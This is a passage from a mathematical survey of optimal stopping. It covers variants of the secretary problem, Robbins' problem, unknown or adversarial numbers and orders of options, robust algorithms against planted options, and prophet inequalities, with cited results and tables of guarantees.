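To get one of the best *k* options, she has to remember only the *k* best values so far. In October 2026, Goldenshluger and Malinovsky characterised the optimal rules for both this top-*k* problem and Robbins' problem. She should stop when the expected reward from the current option is at least a threshold, which depends on the remembered values and is computed by recursion over the number of options still to come. For the top-*k* problem, the recursion has a fixed number of variables, and they computed success probabilities for up to 2,500 options and *k* up to 5. For Robbins' problem, the number of variables grows with each option. They got as far as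 ten options, where the expected rank is 1.79, compared with 2.56 when she uses only ranks. The calculation for seven options took about four hours.

Brice, Bruss and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Robbins' Problem using Markov Decision Processes*, went further by approximating. They divided the range of values into small intervals and let the searcher remember only the best two or three options so far. For 100 options, this gives an expected rank of about 2.22. A rule that ignores earlier options is almost as good, at 2.24. It accepts option *m* of *n* if that option is in the top *c*/(*n* − *m* + *c*) of the distribution, with *c* ≈ 1.95. With 100 options, the searcher therefore starts by accepting only the top 1.9% and becomes less selective with each option.

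| Target | Ranks only | Known distribution |
|---|---|---|
| The best | Solved | Solved |
| One of the best two | Solved | Long-search limit solved, as integrals to evaluate numerically |
| One of the best three or more | Solved | Recursion known, values only computed |
| Lowest expected rank | Solved, limit 3.87 | Recursion known, exact values published for up to four options, limit unknown |

The unknown limit in Robbins' problem is at most about 2.33, which the memoryless rule achieves. Bruss and Ferguson (1993) calculated a lower bound of 1.908 from simplified versions of the problem. Gnedin and Carreira recomputed two easier bounds of the same kind and got slightly lower figures, 1.654 instead of 1.658 and 1.768 instead of 1.782, so 1.908 may be a little too high as well. Sources disagree on whether memory still helps as the search gets longer. Goldenshluger and Malinovsky say that Gnedin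 proved in 2007 that it does, while Brice and colleagues say that the proof covers a related problem and that the original question is still open.

These gaps matter little in practice. Gnedin and Carreira found that when the searcher wants one of the best two, the full rule accepts an option ranked second so far in only 4.6% of the cases where she stops. A simpler rule with two constants comes within 0.03 percentage points of the full rule. Knowing the distribution at all matters far more, improving the expected rank by at least 1.5 places.

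### When a high rank means a low value

An objection to every target in this section is that ranks don't show differences in value, so a searcher could do very well on rank and still miss most of the value on offer.

Settling for a high rank loses little value when the options' values are evenly spread. With 100 options whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the rule that minimizes expected rank achieves at least 97% of the expected maximum on average, while the 37% rule achieves 81%.

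Now suppose the values have a heavy tail, with the chance that an option is worth more than *x* equal to *x*^(−1.1) for every *x* above 1. Most options are worth little and a few are worth an enormous amount, as with the returns on start-up companies. However many options there are, the second best has an expected value only one-eleventh that of the best. The third best has 5% of the best option's expected value, and the fourth best has 3.5%. In a long search, the rule with an expected rank below 4 yields about 28% of the expected hindsight maximum, while the 37% rule yields about 39% despite a far worse average rank.

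The quantile guarantee has the same weakness. Under this distribution, the top 5% begins at a value of about 15, and the top 0.1% at about 534. After 59 draws, she has a 95% chance of having found something worth at least 15, which isn't much above the average draw of 11.

Settling for a high rank makes sense for someone who cares about rank itself or knows that the good options are close in value. Anyone else is assuming that they are close, which the rank guarantees neither require nor establish. As the tail of the distribution gets heavier, the other options become worthless compared with the best one, and the share of the hindsight maximum that a rank rule obtains falls towards its chance of choosing the best option. That chance is 37% for the 37% rule and only about 25% for the rule that minimizes expected rank.

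## When the number or order of options cannot be trusted

The rank rules work under every value distribution because they rely on two other assumptions. The first is that the searcher knows how many options will come, so she knows how far through the search she is. The second is that the options arrive in random order, so the early ones are a fair sample of the rest. A house seller seldom knows how many buyers to expect, and they may not arrive in random order if they talk to one another.

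### Planning for the wrong number

Suppose a searcher expects 100 options. She rejects the first 37 and takes the next record, but some other number of options comes.

| Options that actually come | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the best | 0% | 7.3% | 22.5% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 12.2% |

Expecting too many options does more harm than expecting too few. If there are 37 or fewer, the search ends before the searcher considers accepting any of them. She can't fall back on the last option, because she doesn't know it is the last.

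If she has a prior for the number of options, she can compute a best rule, but it may have her accept records early, refuse them for a while, and then accept them again. Suppose either 3 or 100 options will come, with equal probability. If the second or third option is a record, she should accept it, since the search may be about to end. If a fourth option appears, she knows there are 100, so she should refuse everything through the 37th and accept the next record. Bruss (2020), in *On the 1/e-strategy for the best-choice problem under no information*, traces these separate stretches of acceptance, called "stopping islands", to Presman and Sonin (1972).

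Abdel-Hamid, Bather and Trustrum showed in 1982 that some priors leave her with almost no chance under any rule. *Secretary Problems with Random Number of Candidates* (Zhang and Jaillet, 2023) restates their example. Let *H*ₙ be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The number of options is *i* with probability 1/((*i* + 1)*H*ₙ) for each *i* below *n*, and *n* with probability 1/*H*ₙ. The chance that option *i* appears and is the best of all is then 1/(*iH*ₙ). If option *i* appears, its chance of being a record is 1/*i*. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 1/*H*ₙ at every position, so she gains nothing by waiting. No rule succeeds with probability above 1/*H*ₙ, which is 19.3% for *n* = 100, and she can achieve that by taking the first option.

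### Knowing only an upper limit

Hill and Krengel (1991), in *Minimax-Optimal Stop Rules and Distributions in Secretary Problems*, found the highest chance of choosing the best option that a searcher can guarantee when she knows only that at most *n* options will come. She has to randomize, because always rejecting the first option fails whenever it is the only one, and always taking it succeeds only one time in *n* when all *n* come.

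Hill gives the solution for a hat that holds between one and five numbered cards. The player keeps the first card with probability 26/75. If she goes on and the second card is a record, she keeps it with probability 26/49. From the third card on, she keeps any record.

| Cards in the hat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the highest | 34.7% | 34.7% | 39.1% | 37.3% | 34.7% |

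Her guarantee is therefore 26/75, or 34.7%, compared with 43.3% if she knew that there were five cards.

With an upper limit of 100, under the same construction she takes the first option with probability 17.0%. Her probability of accepting a record then rises gradually to 58% at the 37th option, and from the 38th she accepts every record. This guarantees a 17.0% chance of choosing the best option. Hill and Krengel describe it as "about one time in five", which slightly overstates it, since no rule can exceed 19.3% under the unfavourable prior above. With a limit of 1,000 the guarantee is 12.2%, and it keeps falling roughly like one divided by the logarithm of the limit.

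Zhang and Jaillet found a simpler rule that does nearly as well. The searcher draws a starting position at random before the search and accepts the first record from that position on. With the right probabilities for the draw, she succeeds at least 16.2% of the time when the limit is 100. They also show that if she instead rejects the first 1/e² of the limit (about 13.5%), her chance of success is much better, close to 27% or higher, for all but a tiny share of the possible distributions of the number. This share is measured by picking distributions uniformly at random. Distributions picked this way tend to spread the number fairly evenly, so a search that brings either 3 options or 100 isn't typical of them.

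All these guarantees assume that no opponent chooses when to end the search based on how it is going. Zhang and Jaillet show that if an opponent sees the ranks and the searcher's refusals and can end the search at any moment, no rule guarantees more than 1/√*n*, or 10% when the limit *n* is 100.

### Using a clock instead of a count

The guarantee returns to 1/e if the searcher knows when options tend to arrive. *A Unified Approach to a Class of Best Choice Problems* (Bruss, 1984) models a searcher who knows nothing about how many options will come. Each arrival time is an independent draw from a known continuous distribution over a fixed period, and every order of ranks is equally likely. She waits until each option has a 1/e chance of having arrived, then takes the next option better than all earlier ones. An owner who gives herself twelve weeks to sell, and thinks each buyer is equally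 likely to come at any time in that period, waits about 4.4 weeks.

To see why this works, measure time so that arrivals are uniform between 0 and 1, and let *x* be the moment when she starts accepting records. Suppose the best of *n* options arrives at a later time *u*. She gets it if nothing arrived before *u*, or if the best of the earlier arrivals came before *x*, which has probability *x*/*u*. Averaging over *u* gives a success probability of

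(1 − *x*)ⁿ/*n* + *x* Σ (1 − *x*)ᵏ/*k*, summed from *k* = 1 to *n* − 1.

Adding one more option lowers her chance by (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*n*(*n* + 1)). Her chance therefore falls as the number of options grows, but never below −*x* ln *x*, the long-search formula from the ordinary secretary problem. This lower bound is highest at *x* = 1/e.

| Options that come | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
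| Number unknown, arrival times known | 63.2% | 43.2% | 39.0% | 37.2% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Number known | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 43.3% | 39.9% | 36.8% |

No other rule has a higher guarantee, because even a searcher who knows the number of options cannot beat 1/e in a long search. The searcher ends up with nothing if and only if the best option arrives before she starts accepting, which has probability 1/e for any number of options.

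She does need to know the timing. Bruss argues that people usually find it easier to judge when options will come than how many there will be. Moderate timing errors only slightly reduce her guaranteed chance of success. If 60% of the options have arrived by her starting moment instead of 37%, that chance is still 31%, but if 90% have arrived, it is only 9%. *The Secretary Problem with an Unknown Number of Options* (1981) presents an earlier model with exponentially distributed arrival times, in which the success probability also approaches 1/e as the number of options grows.

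The approach also works for searchers who would settle for a high rank. Bruss and Samuels proved in *A Unified Approach to a Class of Optimal Selection Problems* (1987) that, whatever loss the searcher assigns to each rank, the best rule for infinitely many options has the best worst-case guarantee over all distributions of the number of options. To apply this rule, she treats its switching points as times.

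A rule with the best guarantee isn't necessarily the best in every situation. In 1983 Bruss asked Larry Shepp whether his rule was optimal for someone with no information about the number of options. Bruss and Rogers (2020), in *Answer to an open question concerning the 1/e-strategy for best choice*, showed that it isn't, under one precise reading of "no information". They assume that the expected number of further arrivals in any interval is proportional to the number so far. If the first option arrives just before time 1/e, the searcher should expect only about 1.7 more. Taking that option gives her a 58% chance of getting the best one, twice her chance if she follows the rule and lets it go.

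### How random the order has to be

Suppose the searcher knows the number of options, but an opponent chooses their order. The opponent picks a number *k* from 1 to *n* at random and arranges the options so that each of the first *k* is better than the one before and the rest are worse than all of these. Every option up to the *k*th is a record, so the searcher can't tell when she has reached the best one. She succeeds only if she stops at the *k*th option. Under any rule, her probabilities of stopping at each position during an unbroken run of records add up to at most 1, so on average over *k* she succeeds with probability at most 1/*n*. She can guarantee 1/*n* by choosing a position at random.

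With 100 options, facing this opponent lowers the searcher's guaranteed chance of picking the best option from 37% to 1%. Counting the second-best option as a success hardly helps, because her chance is still at most 3%.

A modest amount of randomness restores a useful guarantee. Suppose a fair coin assigns each option to the first or second part of the search, and the opponent arranges the order within each part. The searcher rejects everything in the first part, then takes the next option that beats all of those. She picks the best option at least a quarter of the time, the same guarantee she gets by rejecting the first half in the ordinary problem. *Random-Order Models* (2020) calls such rules order-oblivious.

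Kesselheim, Kleinberg and Niazadeh (2015), in *Secretary Problems with Non-Uniform Arrival Order*, asked how far one can weaken the assumption. One of their conditions divides the positions into *q* blocks of roughly equal size and considers any *p* options. Every way of distributing those options among the blocks must have at least 1 − δ times the probability it would have if each option landed in a random block. The standard 37% rule then succeeds with probability at least

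1/e − (e + 1)/*q* − δ − (1 − 1/e)ᵖ⁻¹.

With 100 blocks, *p* = 10 and δ = 0.01, this is about 30%, even though the order inside each block may be far from random.

Another of their conditions concerns relative order. If any three options are about equally likely to come in each of their six possible orders, some rule has a chance of success that stays above a fixed positive number however many options there are. The same condition for pairs is too weak. It is met by tossing a fair coin to choose between one order and its reverse, but the opponent can then make quality rise to a peak at a random position and fall afterwards. Whichever end the searcher starts from, every option up to the peak is the best so far, and her chance of success is again at most 1/*n*.

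The order needs very little randomness. Entropy measures randomness in bits, roughly the number of fair coin tosses needed to generate the order. A uniformly random order of 100 options has about 525 bits. Kesselheim and colleagues proved that the minimum entropy needed for a constant chance of success grows only like log log *n*, so squaring the number of options adds a fixed number of bits. An order with this much entropy can bring the chance close to 1/e.

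A few random bits are enough only if the orders they choose among are carefully constructed and the opponent assigns the values before learning which order was chosen. Shuffling only the last 50 of 100 options uses about 214 bits, but the opponent can still put the best option among the first 50 and hide it as before.

### When someone plants some of the options

In practice, most options may arrive at random while a few don't. *Robust Algorithms for the Secretary Problem* (Bradac, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies a search with honest options and planted ones. An opponent first chooses the values of all the options and the arrival times of the planted ones. The honest options then arrive at independent, uniformly random times. The searcher sees each option's value and arrival time, but not whether it is honest. She knows the total number of options, but not how many are planted. If she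 takes a planted option, she keeps its value.

One planted option can break the 37% rule. Suppose nine honest buyers offer between €200,000 and €400,000, and the opponent arranges for a tenth to offer €500,000 at the very start. The owner rejects the first three offers, and no later offer beats €500,000, so at best she takes the last one, which is the highest honest offer only 11% of the time. Taking the first offer isn't safe either, because an opponent who expected that would plant a first offer of €1.

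No rule can do well if the goal is to pick the best honest option. Suppose nine planted options arrive at random times, each better than the one before. The best honest option beats them all, and every other honest option is worse than all of them. Until the best honest option has arrived, each of these ten options is better than everything before it, so the searcher can't tell which one is honest. It is equally likely to be any of the ten in order of arrival, so she picks it with probability at most 1/10. With *r* planted options, the bound is 1/(*r* + 1). Seeing the values doesn't help her, because the opponent can space the planted values so widely that she can't identify the best honest option by a big jump in value.

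Bradac and colleagues therefore lower the target to the second-best honest option. The searcher succeeds if she takes anything at least as good, honest or planted. This helps because two honest options now meet the target. If the second best comes early and the best comes late, a cutoff at the second best's value leads her to an option that meets the target. An adversary who plants more high options to mislead her also gives her more options that would count as a success.

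The lower target is useful only if the two best honest options are close in value, which they often aren't when the distribution has a heavy tail.

### How the algorithm works

The rule for expected value uses the iterated logarithm, *L* = log\* *n*, which is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of *n* before the result is at most 1. *L* is 4 for *n* = 100 and only 5 for *n* = 1 billion. *V* denotes the value of the second-best honest option. The searcher divides the third quarter of the search into *L* short intervals, then picks one of three plans at random.

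1. She takes one of the *n* options at random.
2. She picks a short interval at random, notes the highest value in its first half, and takes the next option that beats it.
3. She picks either the first half of the search or one of the short intervals, and notes the highest value in it. She then guesses how far this value is from *V*, choosing among cutoffs that differ by factors of two, and takes the first later option that reaches her cutoff.

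The opponent can't defeat all three plans at once. If some short interval has no planted option worth *V* or more, the second plan succeeds when she picks that interval, the second-best honest option falls in its first half, and the best comes in the final quarter. To prevent this, the opponent must plant an option worth at least *V* in every interval. But if any option is worth more than *nV*, a random pick earns at least *V* on average.

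Otherwise, the highest value in the first short interval is between *V* and *nV*, which gives her a rough estimate of *V*. If the next interval contains something worth more than *V* log *n*, the third plan catches it often enough to earn a reasonable average. If it doesn't, her estimate is within a factor of log *n*. Repeating the argument narrows that factor to log log *n*, and so on. After *L* steps, she knows *V* to within a constant factor, and a cutoff just below it catches the best honest option if that arrives in the last quarter.

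Her expected payoff is at least a constant times *V*/*L*² for any number of planted options, even if only two are honest, but the constant in the proof is small. With 100 options, the case that relies on the second plan gives a success probability of only about 1 in 1,500, while a random pick finds one of the two best honest options 2% of the time. The result describes how the guarantee behaves in very large searches, and it offers little to an owner with 100 buyers.

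Bradac and colleagues proved that a searcher can get something at least as good as the second-best honest option with probability at least on the order of 1/(log *n*)². They first found a rule that achieves this when the searcher knows the opponent's random strategy. A theorem from game theory then implies that a single rule does as well against every opponent, but the proof doesn't show what that rule is.

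In *Robust Secretary and Prophet Algorithms for Packing Integer Programs*, Argue, Gupta and colleagues (2021) gave an explicit algorithm with a better guarantee. The searcher treats the values from the first quarter as candidate cutoffs and divides the remaining time into more than log *n* intervals. In each interval, she keeps only the candidates that are above the best option the procedure has picked so far and no higher than the highest value in the previous interval, and uses their median as her cutoff. If an option beats the cutoff, the procedure picks it and the lower half of the candidates drops out. If none does, the upper half drops out.

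Eventually no candidate values remain. If the second-best honest option came in the first quarter, its value was a candidate, so the procedure must have picked something at least as good. This assumes that every interval contains a high planted option and that these options get lower over time. Otherwise, versions of the ordinary secretary rule with different sampling periods succeed instead. The procedure picks up to about log *n* options, but the searcher can keep only one, so she decides at random beforehand which pick to keep. Her chance of success is therefore of order 1/log *n*.

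| Target | Bradac and colleagues | Argue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an option at least as good as the second-best honest one | Order 1/(log *n*)², rule not constructed | Order 1/log *n*, explicit rule |
| Expected value, as a share of the second-best honest option's | Order 1/(log\* *n*)² | Order 1/log\* *n* |

When all but two of the options are planted, a searcher who insists on the best honest option succeeds with probability at most 1/(*n* − 1). Lowering the target to the second-best honest option raises the guaranteed probability of success to order 1/log *n*. In a long search, this is a far bigger improvement than the one from settling for the second best in the ordinary secretary problem.

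These guarantees depend on knowing roughly how many options will come. Bradac and colleagues show that an estimate within a constant factor is enough. If a fixed share of the options is honest, the searcher can get such an estimate by counting arrivals in the first half. Without such an assumption, she can guess the number at random, which weakens the guarantee by roughly another factor of log *n*. They also asked whether some rule could guarantee a constant share of the second-best honest option's value. That question is still open, and no improvement on the 2021 bounds seems to have appeared.

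## A high value compared with the best option in hindsight

Without planted options, a searcher can measure her choice against the hindsight maximum. Suppose she sees exactly *n* values, drawn i.i.d. from a distribution on the non-negative numbers. Waiting is free, she has no recall, and she gets zero if she never stops. If *X*_τ is the value at which a rule stops, its competitive ratio is the worst case of

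E[*X*_τ] / E[max(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ)].

Mathematicians call someone who foresees all the values a prophet, and a guarantee of this kind a prophet inequality.

This goal seems easier than picking the best option, because a near miss gets partial credit. A house seller who accepts €390,000 when the best offer was €400,000 fails if only the best counts, but by this measure she gets 97.5% of the best offer.

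### One fixed cutoff when the distribution is known

Suppose first that she knows the distribution. Kim and Perchet (2026), in *Effective Horizons for Prophet Inequalities with Discounted I.I.D. Rewards*, analyse rules that accept every value with the same probability, and without discounting their argument is very short. She sets a cutoff α that each value beats with probability 1/*n*. (If many values tie at α, she tosses a weighted coin to get exactly this probability.) The hindsight maximum can't exceed α plus the sum of all the excesses over α, so

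E[max(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ)] ≤ α + *n* E[(*X* − α)⁺].

The right-hand side is also the average of a value that exceeds α. So when she accepts a value, she gets on average at least the expected hindsight maximum. She accepts nothing only if none of the *n* values exceeds α, which has probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ. The competitive ratio is therefore at least 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is always above 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%.

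In a long search, no fixed cutoff guarantees more than about 63% of the average hindsight maximum. Suppose each of *n* options is worth *n* with probability 1/*n*² and 0.718 otherwise. Both values contribute to the hindsight maximum, which averages about 1.718 when *n* is large. A searcher with a fixed cutoff averages at most about 63% of that, even if she flips a coin to decide whether to accept each ordinary value. If she instead holds out for the prize until the last option and then takes whatever comes, she gets the hindsight maximum every time.

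### Lowering the cutoff over time

A rule that becomes less selective as options run out can guarantee about 74.5% under every distribution. Hill and Kertz (1982) and Kertz (1986) showed that no rule can guarantee more in long searches, and Correa, Foncea and colleagues (2017) found a rule that achieves it. Kehne and Kesselheim (2025), in *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, call this number the Kertz constant. It is the β that solves

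∫₀¹ d*y* / (1/β − 1 + *y* − *y* ln *y*) = 1.

To derive the equation, consider a long search and let *t* be the fraction of options seen so far. Label each value by its level *s*, the average number of options in the whole search that beat it, and let *r*(*s*) be the value at level *s*. The chance that no option beats level *s* is e⁻ˢ, so the expected hindsight maximum is the integral of *r*(*s*)e⁻ˢ over all levels.

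At time *t* she accepts any value whose level is below λ(*t*), which rises from zero, so an option at level *s* becomes acceptable once λ reaches *s*. Let *A*(*s*) be the average time she spends searching after that point. Her expected value is the integral of *r*(*s*)*A*(*s*). If *A*(*s*) = βe⁻ˢ at every level, her expected value is exactly β times the expected hindsight maximum, whatever the distribution.

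Write *y* = e^(−λ(*t*)), which has to fall from 1 to 0 during the search. The condition on *A* makes her chance of still searching at time *t* equal to −β*y*′. That chance starts at 1 and shrinks at rate λ = −ln *y*, so *y*″ = *y*′ ln *y*. Integrating gives

*y*′ = *y* ln *y* − *y* − (1/β − 1).

The time *y* takes to fall from 1 to 0 is the integral in the equation for β, and it must equal 1. With 100 options, she accepts only the top 0.4% of the distribution after a quarter of the search, the top 1% halfway through, and the top 2% after three quarters. She reaches the end without accepting anything about 25% of the time, compared with 37% for the fixed cutoff. (Taking the last option in those cases can only help her.)

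Simpler falling cutoffs come close. According to Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities*, a searcher who knows only the expected hindsight maximum can set her cutoff at 1 − *t* times that value. This guarantees 69%, and a better curve guarantees 74.2%.

### When the distribution is unknown

Under every distribution, the 37% rule has an expected payoff of at least 1/e of the expected value of the best option in hindsight, because whatever the values are, it picks the largest with probability at least 1/e and otherwise gets at least zero.

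Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2018) note in *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* that this argument seems crude because it gives no credit for near misses, but they proved that no rule can guarantee much more than 1/e when *n* is large. For any δ > 0, once *n* is large enough, every rule has some distribution under which it earns at most 1/e + δ of the expected hindsight maximum, even if it uses the exact values, learns from them and randomizes. The 37% rule can still do much better on particular distributions, and it earns 81% of the expected hindsight maximum with 100 uniform values.

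The proof begins by finding values whose size makes almost no difference to the rule. With two options, a rule amounts to a function *p*(*x*), the probability of accepting a first value of *x*. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into a hundred narrow bands, infinitely many whole numbers must have acceptance probabilities in the same band, because there are infinitely many whole numbers and only a hundred bands. The rule accepts each of these numbers, as a first value, with nearly the same probability. For example, if a rule accepts anything above a million, the whole numbers above a million form such a set.

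With more options, the chance of accepting a record at position *i* may depend on all *i* values seen so far, though the proof shows that the order of the earlier ones can be ignored without loss. Instead of the simple counting, the proof now uses a theorem that Frank Ramsey published in 1930. If every group of *i* whole numbers is given one of finitely many colours, then there is an infinite set of whole numbers whose groups of *i* all have the same colour.

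Here, a group's colour is the band that contains the rule's probability of stopping when the largest number in the group arrives last. The proof applies the theorem with *i* = 1, then inside the resulting set with *i* = 2, and so on up to *n*. This leaves an infinite set *V* on which the chance of accepting a record depends almost entirely on its position. Correa and colleagues call the rule value-oblivious on *V*.

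Next they build a distribution from *n*³ + 1 numbers in *V*. The largest, *u*, is at least *n*³ times as large as any of the others. Each option is worth *u* with probability 1/*n*², and otherwise its value is equally likely to be any of the smaller numbers.

About one search in *n* contains *u*, which adds about *u*/*n* to the expected hindsight maximum. The smaller numbers add at most *u*/*n*³, which is negligible. There are so many of them that ties are rare, and *u* seldom appears twice in one search. So a rule's share of the expected hindsight maximum is almost exactly its chance of picking *u* when *u* appears.

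In those searches, *u* is the best of *n* distinct values in random order, and the rule accepts or refuses records according to their positions. With bands about 1/*n*² wide, differences within a band change the rule's chance of success by at most about 1/*n* over the whole search. The problem therefore reduces to the secretary problem, where no rule picks the best option with probability greater than 1/e plus an amount that vanishes as *n* grows.

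### An example with powers of 1,000

In one example, ten options have values that are powers of *M* = 1,000. Each has the top value with probability 1% and is otherwise equally likely to have any of the thousand powers just below it. The top value appears in 9.6% of searches. The next power down is only a thousandth as large, so the top value accounts for more than 99.9% of the expected value of the best option in hindsight.

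A searcher who knew the top value would wait for it and earn nearly all of the expected hindsight maximum. A searcher who doesn't know it might accept only an enormous value, such as *M*²⁰⁰⁰, and otherwise take the last option. The table gives the share of the expected hindsight maximum that she earns with this rule.

| Top value | Cutoff of *M*²⁰⁰⁰ | 37% rule |
|---|---|---|
| *M*¹⁹⁰⁰ | 10% | 40% |
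| *M*²⁰⁰⁰ | 100% | 40% |
| *M*²¹⁰⁰ | 66% | 40% |
| *M*²⁵⁰⁰ | 21% | 40% |
| *M*³⁰⁰⁰ | 10% | 40% |

If the top value is *M*³⁰⁰⁰, every option reaches the cutoff, so she takes the first. If it is *M*¹⁹⁰⁰, none reaches it, so she ends up with the last. Nearly every record is at least a thousand times better than anything before it, so a huge improvement is no sign that she has found the top value.

### Knowing the prior doesn't help

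This proof chooses the distribution to suit the rule. *Unknown I.I.D. Prophets* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for every sufficiently long search, a single prior over finitely many distributions limits all rules to 1/e + δ. The limit applies even to a Bayesian who knows this prior and makes the best possible use of it. The result settled a question that Hill and Kertz asked in 1992 about exchangeable values, whose joint distribution is the same in every order.

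*Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) gave an explicit prior and a proof without Ramsey's theorem. The prior is over *K* candidate distributions, whose values are powers of *M* = *n*³. Under the *h*th candidate, each option is worth the top value *M*ʰ with probability 1/*n*², and each lower power above 1 is slightly less likely than the one above it. The remaining probability goes to the value 1. Each candidate is *M* times less likely than the one before, but its top value is *M* times larger, so all of them contribute about equally to the expected hindsight maximum. If *K* is large and the best value among the first *t* options is *v*, then by Bayes' rule each later option is worth about *v*/*t* on average.

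Now imagine a ticket that pays the sum of all the options from a random position onwards. The probability that this position is *s* or earlier is 1 + ln(*s*/*n*), for *s* between *n*/e and *n*. If the searcher is looking at a record *v* at position *t* in this range, the ticket is worth at least about

*v*(1 + ln(*t*/*n*)) + (*v*/*t*) ∫ₜⁿ (1 + ln(*s*/*n*)) d*s* = *v*.

The first term is the chance that the ticket covers the current option, multiplied by that option's value, and the second accounts for the options still to come. At every other point, too, the ticket is worth at least as much as the option in front of her. So no stopping rule can earn more on average than the ticket is worth at the start. The ticket covers *n*/e options on average. The expected hindsight maximum is nearly the expected sum of all *n* options, because one top value usually dominates that sum. The searcher therefore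 earns, on average, at most about 1/e of the expected hindsight maximum.

With few candidates she may do better. AmaniHamedani and colleagues proved that the best guarantee with *K* known candidates lies between 1/e + *c*/*K*² and 1/e + *c*′/√*K*, for some positive constants *c* and *c*′. They also showed that a computer can approximate the best rule for the prior as closely as desired in a reasonable time, so the limit near 1/e comes from missing information rather than computational difficulty.

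### What the lower target gains

| Guarantee in a long search | Unknown distribution | Known distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the very best option | 36.8% | 58.0% |
| Share of the expected hindsight maximum | 36.8% | 74.5% |

A searcher who doesn't know the distribution does no better in the worst case when her goal is a high value instead of the very best option. Seeing sample values in advance doesn't change this unless the number of samples is a substantial fraction of *n*. Settling for either of the best two options raised her chance of success from 37% to 57% because the second best counted as a full success under every distribution. When she is judged by value, the second best option's worth depends on the distribution, and under the worst distributions it is nearly worthless.

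If the searcher knows the distribution, she knows whether an option just short of the best is worth having. She can then hold out when large payoffs are rare, and settle when the good options are close in value.

### Which restrictions on the distribution help

Knowing an upper limit on the values does not help. The 2020 paper by Correa and colleagues shows that, for each *n*, the difficult distributions can all fit below a common limit. Dividing every value by that limit puts the values between 0 and 1 and leaves their ratios unchanged. An owner who knows that no offer can exceed €400,000 is no better protected if typical offers might be a few cents.

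A floor on the offers improves the guarantee. If every offer is between €200,000 and €400,000, the 37% rule gets the best offer at least 37% of the time and at least half its value otherwise, so it averages at least 68% of that value.

Thin tails help much more. The rule in *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* uses only ranks and is designed to pick one of the best *k* options, with *k* growing slowly as the search gets longer. Its expected loss has two parts. One is the gap between the best value and the (*k* + 1)th best. The other comes from missing the top *k*, which happens with probability at most 11e^(−*k*/24) when there are more than seven options. If the top values are close enough together, a growing *k* makes both parts small compared with the maximum.

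Goldenshluger and Zeevi, who devised this rule, proved that its share of the expected hindsight maximum tends to 100% as *n* grows for two broad classes of distribution. The first includes the normal and exponential distributions, which have thin tails but no upper limit. The second includes the uniform distribution and others that approach an upper limit in a similarly regular way. For uniform values, the lost share is at most of order (ln *n*)/*n*. For exponential values, it shrinks far more slowly, and no rule can make it smaller than order 1/ln *n*.

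In a simulation with 100 options, the rank rule did worse than the best rule for values uniform on [0, 1] when that was the true range, but better than that rule when the true range was [0, 1.5].

These results don't contradict the impossibility proof, which relies on a different distribution for each search length. If each option has a 1% chance of having the top value, a search of ten options will usually not include it. In a search of 1,000 options from the same distribution, the top value appears about ten times, so a searcher who misses it once will probably have another chance to choose it.

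For distributions with power-law tails, Goldenshluger and Zeevi proved that no rule's share tends to 100%, even if the searcher knows the distribution. But a heavy tail alone doesn't limit her to 1/e. In the earlier example, where a value exceeds *x* with probability *x*^(−1.1), the 37% rule earns about 39% of the expected hindsight maximum, while a searcher who knows the distribution can earn about 84% in a long search. If she knows the exponent but not the scale, she can estimate the scale from a small fraction of the options and do almost as well. The impossibility proof relies on a tail that is both heavy and unpredictable, so that the values she has seen don't help her predict how much larger the next record might be.

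In *Learning to Stop with Surprisingly Few Samples*, Russo, Zeevi and Zhang (2021) reached a similar conclusion using a different benchmark, the expected payoff of the best rule for the true distribution. Their searcher discounts the future and knows the shape of the distribution but not its location. She observes a few options, estimates the location, and uses the reservation value that would be right if her estimate were exact.

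As the discount factor δ approaches 1, her loss becomes negligible if the number of options she watches grows faster than the square of ln(1/(1 − δ)). If it grows more slowly, she loses half of the attainable payoff. With heavier tails that are still thinner than a power law, watching a single option is enough. Overestimating the cutoff does much more damage than underestimating it, as with other mistaken cutoffs.

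### When later values are discounted

Now suppose the search can continue indefinitely, and a discount factor δ applies from the second option on. The searcher knows the distribution but cannot return to an earlier option. The hindsight maximum is the largest discounted value.

Kim and Perchet show that she should accept each option with probability 1 − δ, which means the top 10% of the distribution when δ is 0.9. The argument for the fixed cutoff still works with 1/(1 − δ), the sum of all the discount weights, in place of *n*. The option she accepts is therefore worth, before discounting, at least the expected hindsight maximum on average. She is still searching after *i* refusals with probability δⁱ, and by then the discount weight is also δⁱ, so her share is at least

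(1 − δ)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + δ).

Boshuizen had proved in 1994 that no rule can guarantee more. The guarantee is 67% for a discount factor of 0.5, 52.6% for 0.9 and 50.3% for 0.99.

Kim and Perchet also studied searches in which values fall only between phases of equal length, for example when a project's deadline makes later hires less useful. With five long phases and a factor of 0.8 between them, accepting every option with the same well-chosen probability guarantees 59%. As the number of phases grows and the factor approaches 1, this guarantee falls towards one half, and no rule can do better in that limit.

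An example with an endless search shows why more patience doesn't help. Let δ be 0.9, with nearly every option worth 1 but one in a million a prize worth 111,111. Taking the first option yields 1.11 on average, and so does holding out for the prize. Someone with foresight waits only when the prize will come soon enough to be worth it, and otherwise takes the first option, for an average of about 2.11. In a search with a last option and no discounting, the searcher could hold out for the prize and still have an ordinary option at the end. Here she has to choose between them. Even with the best rule for the true distribution, which she knows, she earns only 53% of the expected hindsight maximum, entirely because she can't see the future.

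## What partial or unreliable information is worth

With *n* options, no penalty for waiting and no recall, a searcher can guarantee 36.8% of the expected value of the best option if she knows nothing about the value distribution, and 74.5% if she knows it fully. Most real searchers are somewhere in between. A house seller, for example, may have heard what a few neighbours were offered, or have an estate agent's forecast that could be wrong.

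Feng and colleagues list the guarantees that various authors have proved for different kinds of partial information. The table gives the ones for long searches with i.i.d. values.

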